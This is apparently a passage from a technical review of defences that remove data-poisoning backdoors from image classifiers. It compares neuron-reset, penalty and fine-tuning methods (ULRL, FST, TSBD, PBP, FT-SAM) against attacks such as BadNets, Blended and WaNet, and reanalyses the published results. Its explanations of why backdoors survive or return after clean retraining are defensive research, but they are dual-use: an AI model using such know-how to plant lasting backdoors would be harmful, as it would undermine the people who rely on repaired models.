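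ULRL's method differs slightly from He initialisation because it uses 0.0625 as the limit of the range rather than as the standard deviation. A uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so the new weights have a third of the variance that He and colleagues prescribe. To match it, the limits would have to be $\pm\sqrt{6/512}$, or about ±0.108. The difference probably does no harm, because the rule is meant to stop small errors from multiplying over many layers, and ULRL resets only one layer, with none after it. He and colleagues also gave the last layer of their networks much smaller weights than the rule prescribes.

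The random draw does erase the direction of the old weights. Cosine similarity measures how far two lists of weights point the same way: it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If the new weights $w$ are independent of the old weights $w^{\text{ori}}$, their cosine similarity has

$$\text{mean }0,\qquad \text{standard deviation}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{512}}\approx 0.044$$

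About 95% of draws are therefore within five degrees of perpendicular to the old weights. The reset achieves this without any penalty, so ULRL's penalty on cosine similarity can matter only during retraining, when the weights might turn back toward their old direction.

Much of the backdoor survives the reset, however. The feature extractor still detects the cartoon, and the output neurons that ULRL does not reset keep some of what they learned from the poisoned images. When the network trained on a triggered truck labelled "airplane", each step raised the airplane score and lowered the other nine scores by the same total amount. Eight of the neurons that produce those nine scores still have their old weights, so the trigger probably still lowers their scores.

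### Replacing the whole classifier layer

FST resets all ten output neurons, which have 5,130 parameters in the running example. That is still less than 0.05% of the network, but resetting them erases everything the classifier layer learned, so the network's predictions are no better than chance until retraining begins.

Min, Qin and colleagues also tested this reset without FST's penalty, in a variant they call FT-init. They gave a ResNet-18 a random classifier layer and then trained the whole network on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ASR averaged 89.94% before repair, 74.36% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.60% after FT-init. Clean accuracy was 93.64% after FT-init, slightly higher than the 92.61% after fine-tuning, so relearning all ten classes was evidently not hard. However, resetting the layer without the penalty lowered the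 ASR by less than half.

A second variant, FE-tuning, freezes the classifier layer at its random values and trains only the feature extractor. This reduced the ASR to 15.11%, with a clean accuracy of 91.81%. Because the classifier weights are fixed, training has to change the features to fit them. Min, Qin and colleagues argue that this larger shift in the features disrupts the backdoor. Their result suggests that resetting the classifier layer works partly by forcing changes in the feature extractor.

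The reset also has to cover enough layers. VGG19-BN, another image-recognition network, has several linear layers, not just one, after its convolutional layers. FST failed when Min, Qin and colleagues applied it only to the last linear layer, but the average ASR fell to 6.18% when they applied it to all of them.

### How many neurons to reset

The control in which Min, Pham and Sun reset random output neurons ran from one neuron to all ten. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, followed by the ASR after retraining:

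| Neurons reset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULRL's choice | −2.36 / 2.70% | −1.64 / 0.54% | +0.29 / 0.06% |
| 1 random | −3.4 / 14.28% | −1.94 / 66.26% | +0.18 / 62.91% |
| 2 random | −4.72 / 2.67% | −1.93 / 57.78% | −7.92 / 45.57% |
| 5 random | −12.2 / 2.10% | −3.43 / 2.77% | −19.35 / 28.24% |
| All 10 | −12.2 / 0.53% | −3.46 / 0.04% | −32.36 / 0.05% |

Resetting all ten neurons removes the backdoor in every case, presumably because the target neuron is always among them. (The paper gives no spread over repeated draws, so the results for one, two and five neurons may depend on which neurons came up.)

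The full reset can't by itself explain the losses of 12 and 32 points in the last row. FST resets the same ten neurons, and in the same paper clean accuracy after FST fell by only 2.11 points on BadNets and 1.72 on Blended, and rose by 0.52 on WaNet.

The retraining settings are a more likely cause. ULRL adds up the cosine similarities of all the neurons it has reset and multiplies the sum by 0.7. With ten neurons, this penalty can be five times as large as with two, while the classification loss stays on the same scale. Min, Pham and Sun don't mention adjusting the 0.7 for the larger resets. FST uses a different penalty, half as many passes over the data and twice the learning rate. ULRL's heavier penalty did help remove the backdoor on Blended, where its full reset left an ASR of 0.04%, compared with 11.50% for FST.

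FST looks much worse on CIFAR-100, where it lost 22.62 points on BadNets and ULRL lost 1.35. Min, Pham and Sun argue that a full reset discards useful knowledge, and that is a real danger with 100 classes and only 500 clean images. But tuning also matters, and they ran FST for only 15 passes in batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.001. That is about 30 training steps, which is very little for 100 new output neurons. Min, Qin and colleagues used the same learning rate for CIFAR-100, but they had a pretrained network, 2,500 clean images and batches of 32, which gave nearly 1,200 steps. Their model lost only about five points.

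The same shortage of data and training may affect ULRL. On the BadNets model for CIFAR-100, Min, Pham and Sun raised ULRL's limit on the number of reset neurons from one to ten:

| Limit on reset neurons | Change in clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59 points | 1.09% |
| 2 | −1.35 points | 0.00% |
| 3 | −2.21 points | 0.00% |
| 5 | −4.02 points | 0.00% |
| 10 | −7.21 points | 0.00% |

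Before the repair, this model classified 67.23% of test images correctly. Losing one average class completely would lower its accuracy by about 0.67 points, and losing ten would lower it by about 6.7. The measured drops are close to these values, as they would be if the reset neurons had never relearned their classes. This is plausible because each class has only about five clean images and ULRL takes only about 40 small training steps.

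If this happened, the ASR is near zero partly because the model has lost its target class. A defender who checked only overall accuracy would barely notice the loss of one class in a hundred. The model's accuracy on clean images of the target class would show whether it did, but Min, Pham and Sun report only overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ULRL lowers accuracy by 2.36 points on BadNets, which is too little for the model to have lost a whole class.

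### Last-layer resets in watermark removal

Before any of these methods existed, researchers reset the last layer to test whether a thief could remove a watermark. Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed using a backdoor as a watermark to prove who owns a model. The owner trains the network to give secret, randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract images. Another network that gives those labels is almost certainly a copy.

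Adi and colleagues then simulated an attack by someone who had stolen the network. They replaced the output layer with random weights and retrained either that layer alone or the whole network. They used as many training examples and passes as the original training had, with far more examples than the clean sets in the backdoor experiments contained. However, they kept the learning rate at its small final value.

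The outcome depended on when the owner added the watermark. If the network had learned the secret labels from the start of its training, it still produced most of them after either kind of reset. If the owner had added the watermark to a finished network, a reset followed by retraining of all layers greatly reduced it, especially on CIFAR-100. Adi and colleagues saw the same difference when they added a second watermark to an already watermarked network. The reset and retraining sharply weakened the new watermark but left the original intact.

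This may help to explain another result from Min, Qin and colleagues, who planted backdoors in Swin, a larger, pretrained image model, by fine-tuning it on poisoned data for ten passes. A fresh classifier layer worked almost as well without FST's penalty as with it, leaving an average ASR of 0.38% on CIFAR-100 compared with 0.34%. A backdoor added late to a trained network may depend more on the classifier layer. But Swin also differs from ResNet-18 in size and design, so the timing of the attack isn't the only possible reason.

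Adi and colleagues also found that retraining on new images left most of the watermark mechanism in the feature extractor. They took networks that had learned the watermark from the start, gave them a random output layer, and retrained all their layers for twenty passes over STL-10, a different set of images. They then put the original output layer back. The network first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the secret label for 72% of the abstract images, and the one first trained on CIFAR-100 did so for 62%. The rates for networks without the watermark were 7% and 1%.

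Unlike the backdoors in the rest of the literature, these watermarks have no shared trigger or single target class for a method like ULRL to find, because each abstract image has its own label. The network may have memorised the 100 images individually.

*Neural Network Laundering* (2020), which describes a method for removing such watermarks, reports that resetting neurons in one layer is not enough. But resetting all the early layers sends the deeper layers activations they never learned to handle.

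## Retraining without letting the backdoor return

Resetting the right neurons is not enough to remove a backdoor, because training on clean images can bring it back. Min, Pham and Sun ran ULRL on four CIFAR-10 models with and without its penalty on returning to the old weights. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy in percentage points, followed by the ASR after retraining:

| Attack | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
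|---|---|---|
| BadNets | −2.36 / 2.70% | −3.22 / 22.26% |
| Blended | −1.64 / 0.54% | −3.15 / 96.54% |
| SIG | +3.60 / 0.00% | +3.49 / 28.06% |
| WaNet | +0.29 / 0.06% | +0.70 / 86.09% |

Without the penalty, the Blended and WaNet models ended up almost as vulnerable as they were before the repair. Resetting two random neurons while keeping the penalty left them less vulnerable. The penalty may matter more than the choice of neurons on these two attacks, unless the random neurons included the target neuron.

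(The starting ASRs that this ablation lists for Blended and SIG disagree with the main results. The gap is largest for SIG, at 1.40% instead of 98.27%. If the SIG model had really started at 1.40%, clean images would have created a backdoor rather than restored one. The other SIG figures match the main results, so the 1.40% is probably an error.)

### How clean images can restore a backdoor

None of the clean images contains the trigger, so nothing in the retraining data links it to the airplane class. The backdoor likely returns because ULRL does not reset the feature extractor, which still responds to the trigger.

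Suppose the feature extractor stays fixed while the airplane neuron learns again from random weights. Each step on a clean image $x_i$ adds a multiple of that image's features to the neuron's weights. The multiple is positive if the image shows an airplane and negative otherwise. After retraining, the weights are

$$w_0 = w_{\text{init}}+\sum_i c_i\,\phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad c_i>0 \text{ for airplanes},\quad c_i<0 \text{ for other classes}$$

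and, leaving out the bias, the airplane score of a triggered truck $x'$ is

$$w_0\cdot\phi(\theta;x') = w_{\text{init}}\cdot\phi(\theta;x')+\sum_i c_i\,\phi(\theta;x_i)\cdot\phi(\theta;x')$$

The original training taught the network to give airplanes and triggered images the same label, and one easy way to do that is to give them similar features. If so, the airplane terms in the sum are large and the triggered truck gets a high airplane score. The new neuron has learned to recognise airplanes and any other image to which the feature extractor gives similar features.

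The output neurons that ULRL doesn't reset may also help the backdoor return. If the trigger still lowers their scores, even a modest score for the airplane neuron could be the highest. This could matter in the running example, because at 10% poisoning the triggered images seem to form a cluster separate from the real airplanes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also returns after all the output neurons are reset. Min, Qin and colleagues tested FT-init, their full reset without a penalty, on 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, and the ASR still averaged 43.90%.

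On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, retraining sometimes strengthened the backdoor. For the SIG attack with 0.4% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 63.87% to 93.14% after FT-init. For several attacks on this dataset, the ASR also rose as training continued.

TSBD's results fit this explanation too. When Lin and colleagues retrained their Blended model without a penalty, the ASR rose back to only 6.39%, compared with 96.54% for ULRL on what is probably the same model. TSBD zeroes weights inside the feature extractor, which should leave weaker trigger features for the output neurons to use. However, Lin and colleagues used five times as many clean images and different training settings, so the reset may not account for the whole difference.

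### Moving the classifier away from its old weights

FST tries to prevent the return by penalising any resemblance between the new classifier layer and the old one. After resetting the layer, it solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),y\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|w\|_2=\|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2$$

Here $w^{\text{ori}}$ holds the old weights of the whole layer, and $\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The inner product is large and positive when the new weights resemble the old ones, and negative when they point the other way. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.2 for CIFAR-10. After every training step, FST rescales the layer's weights to their original length so that the constraint still holds.

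Min, Qin and colleagues would have preferred to push the features of triggered images away from those of clean images, but a defender has no triggered images. They use the old classifier weights in place of triggered images, since those weights fitted the features that the backdoor relied on. If the new classifier has to differ from the old one and still classify clean images correctly, the feature extractor has to change as well.

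The length constraint is necessary because the inner product has no lower limit. If the old weights are $(1,0)$ and the new weights are $(0.6,0.8)$, their inner product is 0.6. Its gradient with respect to the new weights is always the old weight vector. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent moves the new weights to $(0.1,0.8)$, then to $(-0.4,0.8)$, then to $(-0.9,0.8)$, and never stops. After 100 steps they are $(-49.4,0.8)$.

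The classification loss doesn't prevent this growth. Suppose the network classifies every clean image correctly and the inner product is already negative. Multiplying the classifier's weights and biases by ten leaves every prediction the same but makes the network more confident, so the classification loss falls. The penalty also becomes ten times as negative. Larger factors reduce the total loss further, without limit.

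When the length is fixed, the inner product equals $\|w^{\text{ori}}\|^2$ times the cosine similarity between the new and old layers, so it can't fall below $-\|w^{\text{ori}}\|^2$. In the experiments, training was steadier with the constraint, and clean accuracy recovered in fewer passes. Min, Qin and colleagues also credit the constraint for FST needing little data. With only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, the overall ASR stayed below 2%.

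The next table compares FST with FT-init, averaged over all the attacks and poisoning rates tried on each dataset. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the ASR:

| Dataset and network | Before repair | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.06% / 87.81% | 93.43% / 43.90% | 93.07% / 0.52% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.40% / 82.13% | 97.29% / 67.04% | 96.17% / 0.41% |
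| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin | 85.22% / 95.41% | 80.38% / 1.90% | 79.67% / 0.19% |

The two methods differ in training length as well as in the penalty. On CIFAR-10, FT-init trained for 100 passes and FST for ten, which gave the backdoor more time to return under FT-init. Varying $\alpha$ within FST gives better evidence of the penalty's effect. On BadNets and Blended, the ASR dropped below 5% as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.1. Larger values kept it below 4% and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

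On Tiny-ImageNet the two methods were nearly the same, because FST's $\alpha$ was only 0.001, 200 times smaller than on CIFAR-10. It was equally small on CIFAR-100. These small values may be another reason why, on the Swin models, a fresh classifier layer worked almost as well without the penalty.

The penalty seems to change the features. In a two-dimensional plot of a Blended model with 1% poisoning, triggered images still lay among the airplanes after FT-init, but formed a separate group after FST. Min, Qin and colleagues also tried Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered and clean features together. FT-init left an ASR of 48.67% and FST left 1.37%. However, the separate group in the Blended plot means that the feature extractor still distinguishes triggered images from clean ones, even though the classifier no longer labels them as airplanes.

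### Penalising direction alone

ULRL applies its penalty only to $S$, the set of neurons that it has reset, and uses the cosine similarity of each neuron's new and old weights:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),y\big)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{\text{ori}}}{\|w_i\|_2\,\|w_i^{\text{ori}}\|_2}$$

Training updates the whole network, but this extra term applies only to the reset neurons. Min, Pham and Sun reason that a neuron stores backdoor information in the direction of its weights rather than in their length. This makes sense for an output neuron, since the direction determines which combination of features raises its score and the length only determines by how much.

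To see what the penalty does to one neuron, write $u$ for its current weights, $o$ for its old ones and $c$ for their cosine similarity. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_u c=\frac{o}{\|u\|\,\|o\|}-\frac{(u\cdot o)\,u}{\|u\|^3\,\|o\|}=\frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(\frac{o}{\|o\|}-c\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right)$$

Taking the inner product with $u$ gives

$$u\cdot\nabla_u c=\frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(\frac{u\cdot o}{\|o\|}-c\,\|u\|\right)=\frac{1}{\|u\|}\big(c\,\|u\|-c\,\|u\|\big)=0$$

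The gradient is always perpendicular to the current weights, so it turns them without making them longer or shorter. In the example with $o=(1,0)$ and $u=(0.6,0.8)$, the length of $u$ is 1 and the cosine is 0.6, which gives

$$\nabla_u c=(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.64,-0.48)$$

and $0.6\times0.64-0.8\times0.48=0$. A step of size 0.5 against this gradient moves the weights to $(0.28,1.04)$. The cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.26, while the length rises only from 1 to about 1.08. The length would not change at all if the steps were infinitely small. Training steps are finite, so each one moves the weights slightly outwards along a tangent.

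The cosine can't fall below −1, so the penalty has a minimum and ULRL doesn't need to constrain the weights' length. The penalty doesn't affect weight growth caused by the classification loss, and its gradient shrinks as the weights get longer.

In the running example, the ASR is 28.09% after three passes over the clean set and 0.49% after eight, and then hardly changes. Each pass has two steps, so the backdoor is almost gone after about 16 steps. The reset leaves the new weights nearly perpendicular to the old ones, and the penalty turns them further away. A rough calculation from ULRL's settings suggests that the penalty alone could turn them to about 155 degrees from the old direction in the full 40 steps, though the classification loss presumably keeps the angle smaller.

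FST fixes the length of the layer's weights, so its penalty is a multiple of a cosine and depends only on their direction. Min, Pham and Sun criticise FST for emphasising the size of the weights and neglecting their direction, but this would be true only of an inner product without the fixed length. A more important difference between the methods is that FST uses one cosine for the whole layer, while ULRL penalises the airplane neuron directly. Under FST, the other nine neurons could lower the cosine while the airplane neuron stayed close to its old weights.

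Min, Pham and Sun also replaced the cosine in ULRL with an inner product, without constraining the length of the weights. On Blended, the ASR rose from 0.54% to 14.51%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.83% to 84.23%. This confirms that an unconstrained inner product is risky, but it doesn't test FST. They kept the other settings the same, including the coefficient, but the two penalties still differ in strength because the gradient of the inner product grows with the length of the old weights and the gradient of the cosine doesn't.

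Both penalties constrain the weights rather than the network's behaviour. For example, adding the same vector to the weights of all ten output neurons shifts every score equally and changes no prediction, but it can turn the airplane neuron's weights far from their old direction. A low cosine between its old and new weights therefore doesn't prove that the network responds differently to the trigger.

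### How strong the penalty has to be

Min, Pham and Sun varied ULRL's coefficient on two CIFAR-10 models. The cells again give the change in clean accuracy, followed by the ASR:

| Penalty strength | BadNets | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ | −3.22 / 22.26% | +0.70 / 86.09% |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | −2.39 / 13.40% | +0.51 / 4.31% |
| $\alpha=0.7$ | −2.36 / 2.70% | +0.29 / 0.06% |
| $\alpha=1.0$ | −5.39 / 0.80% | +0.11 / 0.10% |

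The ULRL paper describes the method as robust over a broad range of $\alpha$ values, but the BadNets results support this less than the WaNet results do. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers accuracy by another three points. Lowering it to 0.3 leaves an ASR of 13.40%, which a defender would not notice, because clean accuracy differs by only 0.03 points between 0.3 and 0.7.

The penalty also can't explain ULRL's results on the other datasets. For GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Min, Pham and Sun set $\alpha$ to 0.001 for PreAct-ResNet18 and lowered the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.001. By the same rough calculation as before, the penalty would then turn the weights by less than a tenth of a degree. Yet the ASR after repair was 0.00% for every attack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and for all but Blind on GTSRB. The backdoor may instead have failed to return because the reset neurons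 barely relearned their classes in so few steps. The ablation without the penalty covers only CIFAR-10, where the penalty is strong.

### Penalising the gradient instead

TSBD makes no comparison with the old weights. Its penalty comes from a measurement of gradients, which show how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the weights. During one pass of clean unlearning, Lin and colleagues recorded the average size of each neuron's gradient in the last convolutional layer. The gradients were larger in backdoored networks than in a clean one. They call such neurons more active, and try to suppress this activity during retraining by adding the length of the gradient to the loss:

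$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|_2$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, including the classifier layer. To minimise the new loss, the defender needs its gradient. With $g=\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, this is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)=g+\lambda\,H\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

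For a network with 11 million weights, $H$ would have more than 100 trillion entries. But the formula needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, which says how the gradient changes when the weights move a little in that direction. TSBD estimates this change by moving the weights a short distance $r$ uphill and computing the gradient again:

$$H\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\approx\frac{g'-g}{r},\qquad g'=\nabla\mathcal{L}\!\left(\theta+r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

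Substituting this and writing $\alpha=\lambda/r$ gives a weighted average of two gradients:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta)\approx(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,g'$$

Each training step computes $g$ at the current weights and $g'$ at weights shifted slightly in the direction that increases the loss, then updates the original weights with the average. TSBD uses $r=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.7$, so $\lambda=0.035$. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation per step.

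Consider a model with one positive weight $\theta$ and loss $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$. Then $g=h\theta$ and $g'=h\theta+hr$. Their average is $h\theta+\lambda h$, so the penalty adds a term proportional to the curvature $h$. The penalty therefore favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

Lin and colleagues compared three ways to continue after the reset. Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the ASR:

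| Retraining | BadNets | Blended | LF | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.94% / 0.00% | 82.72% / 0.00% | 82.42% / 0.00% | 83.10% / 0.00% |
| Without the penalty | 90.66% / 1.69% | 91.40% / 6.39% | 91.51% / 5.57% | 91.12% / 7.60% |
| With the penalty | 90.72% / 1.37% | 91.61% / 2.61% | 91.20% / 2.64% | 91.57% / 1.66% |

Retraining recovers eight to ten points of accuracy with or without the penalty. The penalty makes the backdoor return less on all four attacks without consistently lowering accuracy. However, it has much less to prevent than ULRL's penalty does, because ordinary retraining after TSBD's reset never brings the ASR above 8%.

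It is less clear why the penalty works, since the gradient is computed on clean images and the penalty treats all weights alike, whether or not TSBD reset them. Backdoored networks have larger gradients, but this doesn't show that large gradients help a backdoor return. A backdoor may be less likely to return when the solution is flatter, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

Lin and colleagues also varied $r$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The ASR stayed between 1.04% and 1.63%, so they conclude that the method is insensitive to both settings. But they ran this test on BadNets, where removing the penalty raises the ASR by only 0.32 points. Blended or SSBA would have been a harder test. The learning rate matters more than either setting. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but did not remove some of the stronger attacks.

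### Training on an imitation of the trigger

Instead of constraining weights or gradients, a defender can train the network to resist an estimate of the trigger's effect. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* does this with the shift in features that it estimates for the suspected target class. If $s$ is that shift, the retraining loss over $n$ clean images is

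$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(w;\phi(\theta;x_i)),y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(w;\phi(\theta;x_i)+s),y_i\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term preserves accuracy on clean images. The right-hand term adds the shift to a clean image's features and trains the network to still give the correct label. For example, the network should still classify a clean image of a truck as a truck after its features have moved towards "airplane". $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. This method addresses the suspected cause of the backdoor's return more directly than a penalty on old weights, and in the paper's experiments it worked better than using the same shift to choose neurons for pruning. But it depends on a good estimate of the shift, because if the real trigger moves the features in another direction, the network will have been trained on the wrong shift.

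### When the cause of the fault remains

A fault can return after repair if its cause is still present, as in one related case outside the backdoor literature. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) studies networks trained on slightly altered images to resist attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, such a network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. The paper adapts several backdoor repairs to this fault, including one that resets some of the first layers and retrains the whole network with an inner-product constraint. One pass of fine-tuning can resolve the fault, but the fault tends to recur. According to the paper, this is because backdoor repairs are designed to move a finished model out of a bad state, whereas here the training that produced the fault continues after the repair.

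### Reversing the gradient in malware classifiers

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) repair networks that classify software as malicious or benign. An attacker can add a trigger, which is a set of feature values, to a malicious program so that the network labels it "benign". Nguyen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on clean data often leads back to the backdoored behaviour. Their method tries to prevent this by changing the direction of training for selected neurons.

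PBP starts by training a new network from random weights on the clean set. The loss penalizes wrong labels and activations whose mean and variance in each layer differ from those of the backdoored network. The neurons with the largest gradients during this training form the mask, PBP's list of suspected neurons.

PBP then returns to the backdoored network and adds random noise to all its weights, which takes the place of a reset. Retraining alternates between ordinary steps and steps that reverse the gradient for the masked neurons:

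$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\; m\odot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } i \text{ is in the mask}\\ \;\;\,1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

PBP retrains the network with learning rate $\eta$ but reverses the gradient for masked neurons, so that their updates increase the loss on clean data while updates to the other neurons reduce it. Reversing the gradient at every step would damage ordinary classification too much, so PBP alternates between reversed and ordinary updates.

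This amounts to clean unlearning of selected neurons, used to repair the network rather than diagnose it. That is surprising because Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning made backdoor neurons respond more strongly to the trigger. The noise may be responsible for much of the backdoor's removal. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the noise, both the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell.

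They tested PBP on EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, and AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps. On EMBER the trigger works for any malicious program, while on AndroZoo it protects only one malware family. The clean set was 10% of the training data. The cells give clean accuracy, followed by the ASR:

| Dataset | Data poisoned | Before repair | FST | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.01% / 99.23% | 99.07% / 99.61% | 96.57% / 17.83% |
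| EMBER | 1% | 98.94% / 98.79% | 99.04% / 99.59% | 96.52% / 15.44% |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 98.53% / 82.91% | 98.66% / 81.12% | 96.76% / 3.83% |
| AndroZoo | 1% | 98.56% / 99.90% | 98.68% / 98.76% | 96.88% / 13.26% |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 98.58% / 99.45% | 98.55% / 0.01% | 96.64% / 4.73% |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 98.59% / 99.72% | 98.63% / 1.90% | 96.86% / 0.89% |

FST and FT-init both fail on EMBER, with ASRs above 99%. But EMBER is a poor test of whether a repair removes a backdoor. The attacker builds the trigger from features that already suggest benign software, so a network that never saw poisoned data still labels up to 90% of the triggered malware as benign. Removing everything the poison added would still leave a very high ASR. PBP gets well below that level by making the network more likely to label programs as malicious. On EMBER with 0.5% poisoning, the network's overall error rate rises from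 0.99% to 3.43%, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to false alarms on benign software.

AndroZoo is a fairer test because a clean network has an ASR of only 0.01% on it. FST hardly lowers the ASR when 0.5% or 1% of the data is poisoned. At 2%, it does as well as PBP or better, without PBP's loss of accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the repaired AndroZoo models for another 20 passes on the same clean set, this time using only the ordinary loss. Clean accuracy rose by 0.69 to 1.42 points. The ASR rose from 3.83% to 5.73% in the model with 0.5% poisoning and fell in the other three. Ordinary training therefore did not restore these backdoors, although it had restored the one in ULRL's Blended model.

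## Selective resets compared with fine-tuning the whole model

Whole-model fine-tuning is the simplest repair. The defender keeps training all the weights on the clean set, without finding or resetting suspicious neurons. This works against some attacks but not others. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a BadNets model on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the ASR fell from 95.03% to 1.48%, but the same treatment left a Blended model with an ASR of 96.11%.

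### Why plain fine-tuning often changes so little

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) examined a network's weights and gradients to see why fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a model backdoored with the Blended attack for 100 passes over 2,500 clean images, and its attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the norm of each neuron's weights had hardly changed. The gradients were tiny, and no larger for neurons that respond to the trigger than for the rest.

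The gradients are tiny because the network already classifies the clean images correctly. Each training step adjusts the correct class's output neuron in proportion to how far that class's probability falls short of 1. If a reset cuts the probability from 0.99 to 0.1, the shortfall grows from 0.01 to 0.9, and the step becomes 90 times as large. A reset therefore both erases old weights and lets the clean images produce larger updates during retraining.

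The weights of neurons that only the trigger activates receive even less gradient. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on an image outputs zero and has zero slope, so the image adds nothing to the gradient of the neuron's incoming or outgoing weights. But Lin and colleagues found that backdoor neurons respond to clean images too, so the low loss is probably the more general reason for the small gradients.

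Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation fairly well. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 17.10% or less on the four models with the lowest clean accuracy, which had the most left to learn. Of the four with the highest clean accuracy, it failed on three (Blended, LF and SSBA) and succeeded on the fourth, Trojan, an attack that optimises its trigger to excite chosen neurons. However, accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the same three attacks survived on Tiny-ImageNet even though all seven models started within about two points of each other in clean accuracy.

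*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so training ends there wherever it starts. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and the backdoor is intact at some of them. The paper also shows that fine-tuning removes the backdoor fastest when the learning rate starts large and then shrinks, an idea that reappears in one of the stronger methods below.

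Min, Qin and colleagues tested four attacks at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% and found that fine-tuning worked at high rates but mostly failed at 5% or less. They also tried linear probing, which trains only the classifier layer. At rates of 10% and above, this brought the ASR below 5% on BadNets, Blended and SSBA. At 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR rose slightly, from 89.94% to 90.91%. They attribute this to the entanglement seen in their feature plots. A linear layer gives similar scores to similar features, so if triggered images have nearly the same features as airplanes, no classifier layer can separate the two. Removing the backdoor then requires changing the feature extractor, and plain fine-tuning doesn't change it enough.

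Entanglement can't explain every failure of fine-tuning. The Blended models that resisted fine-tuning in the experiments of Lin and colleagues and of Zhu, Wei and colleagues had a poisoning rate of 10%, a rate at which Min, Qin and colleagues report that fine-tuning works. In a plot by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, the triggered images still formed a separate cluster after fine-tuning, yet the ASR was still 82.22%. Separate features make a repair possible, but fine-tuning must still change the weights enough to remove the backdoor.

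Chance may also affect these results. With 5% clean data, the ASR of an Input-Aware model after fine-tuning was 1.72% in one paper and 65.85% in the other, although both used the same learning rate and batch size. For the Trojan attack, Zhu, Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 99.70% with 1% clean data, 35.50% with 5% and 99.61% with 10%. There is no obvious reason why doubling the clean data would bring a backdoor back, so a different random draw is the more likely cause.

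### Fine-tuning at the worst nearby weights

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu, Wei and colleagues, tries to make fine-tuning move the weights that matter. It adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights instead of at the weights themselves:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}\big(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|\big)$$

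Here $w$ holds all the network's weights, $\epsilon$ is a shift in them, and $\rho$ limits its size. The matrix $T_w$ allows large weights to shift further than small ones. With $g$ for the gradient at the current weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate, each training step first finds the approximate worst shift and then updates the weights using the gradient at the shifted point:

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_w\,g\|_2},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon)$$

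If two weights are 2 and 0.1, both have a gradient of 1, and $\rho=0.5$, the shift is about 1.00 for the large weight and 0.0025 for the small one, a ratio of 400. With the shifted weights, the network makes mistakes on clean images again, so the gradient is no longer tiny.

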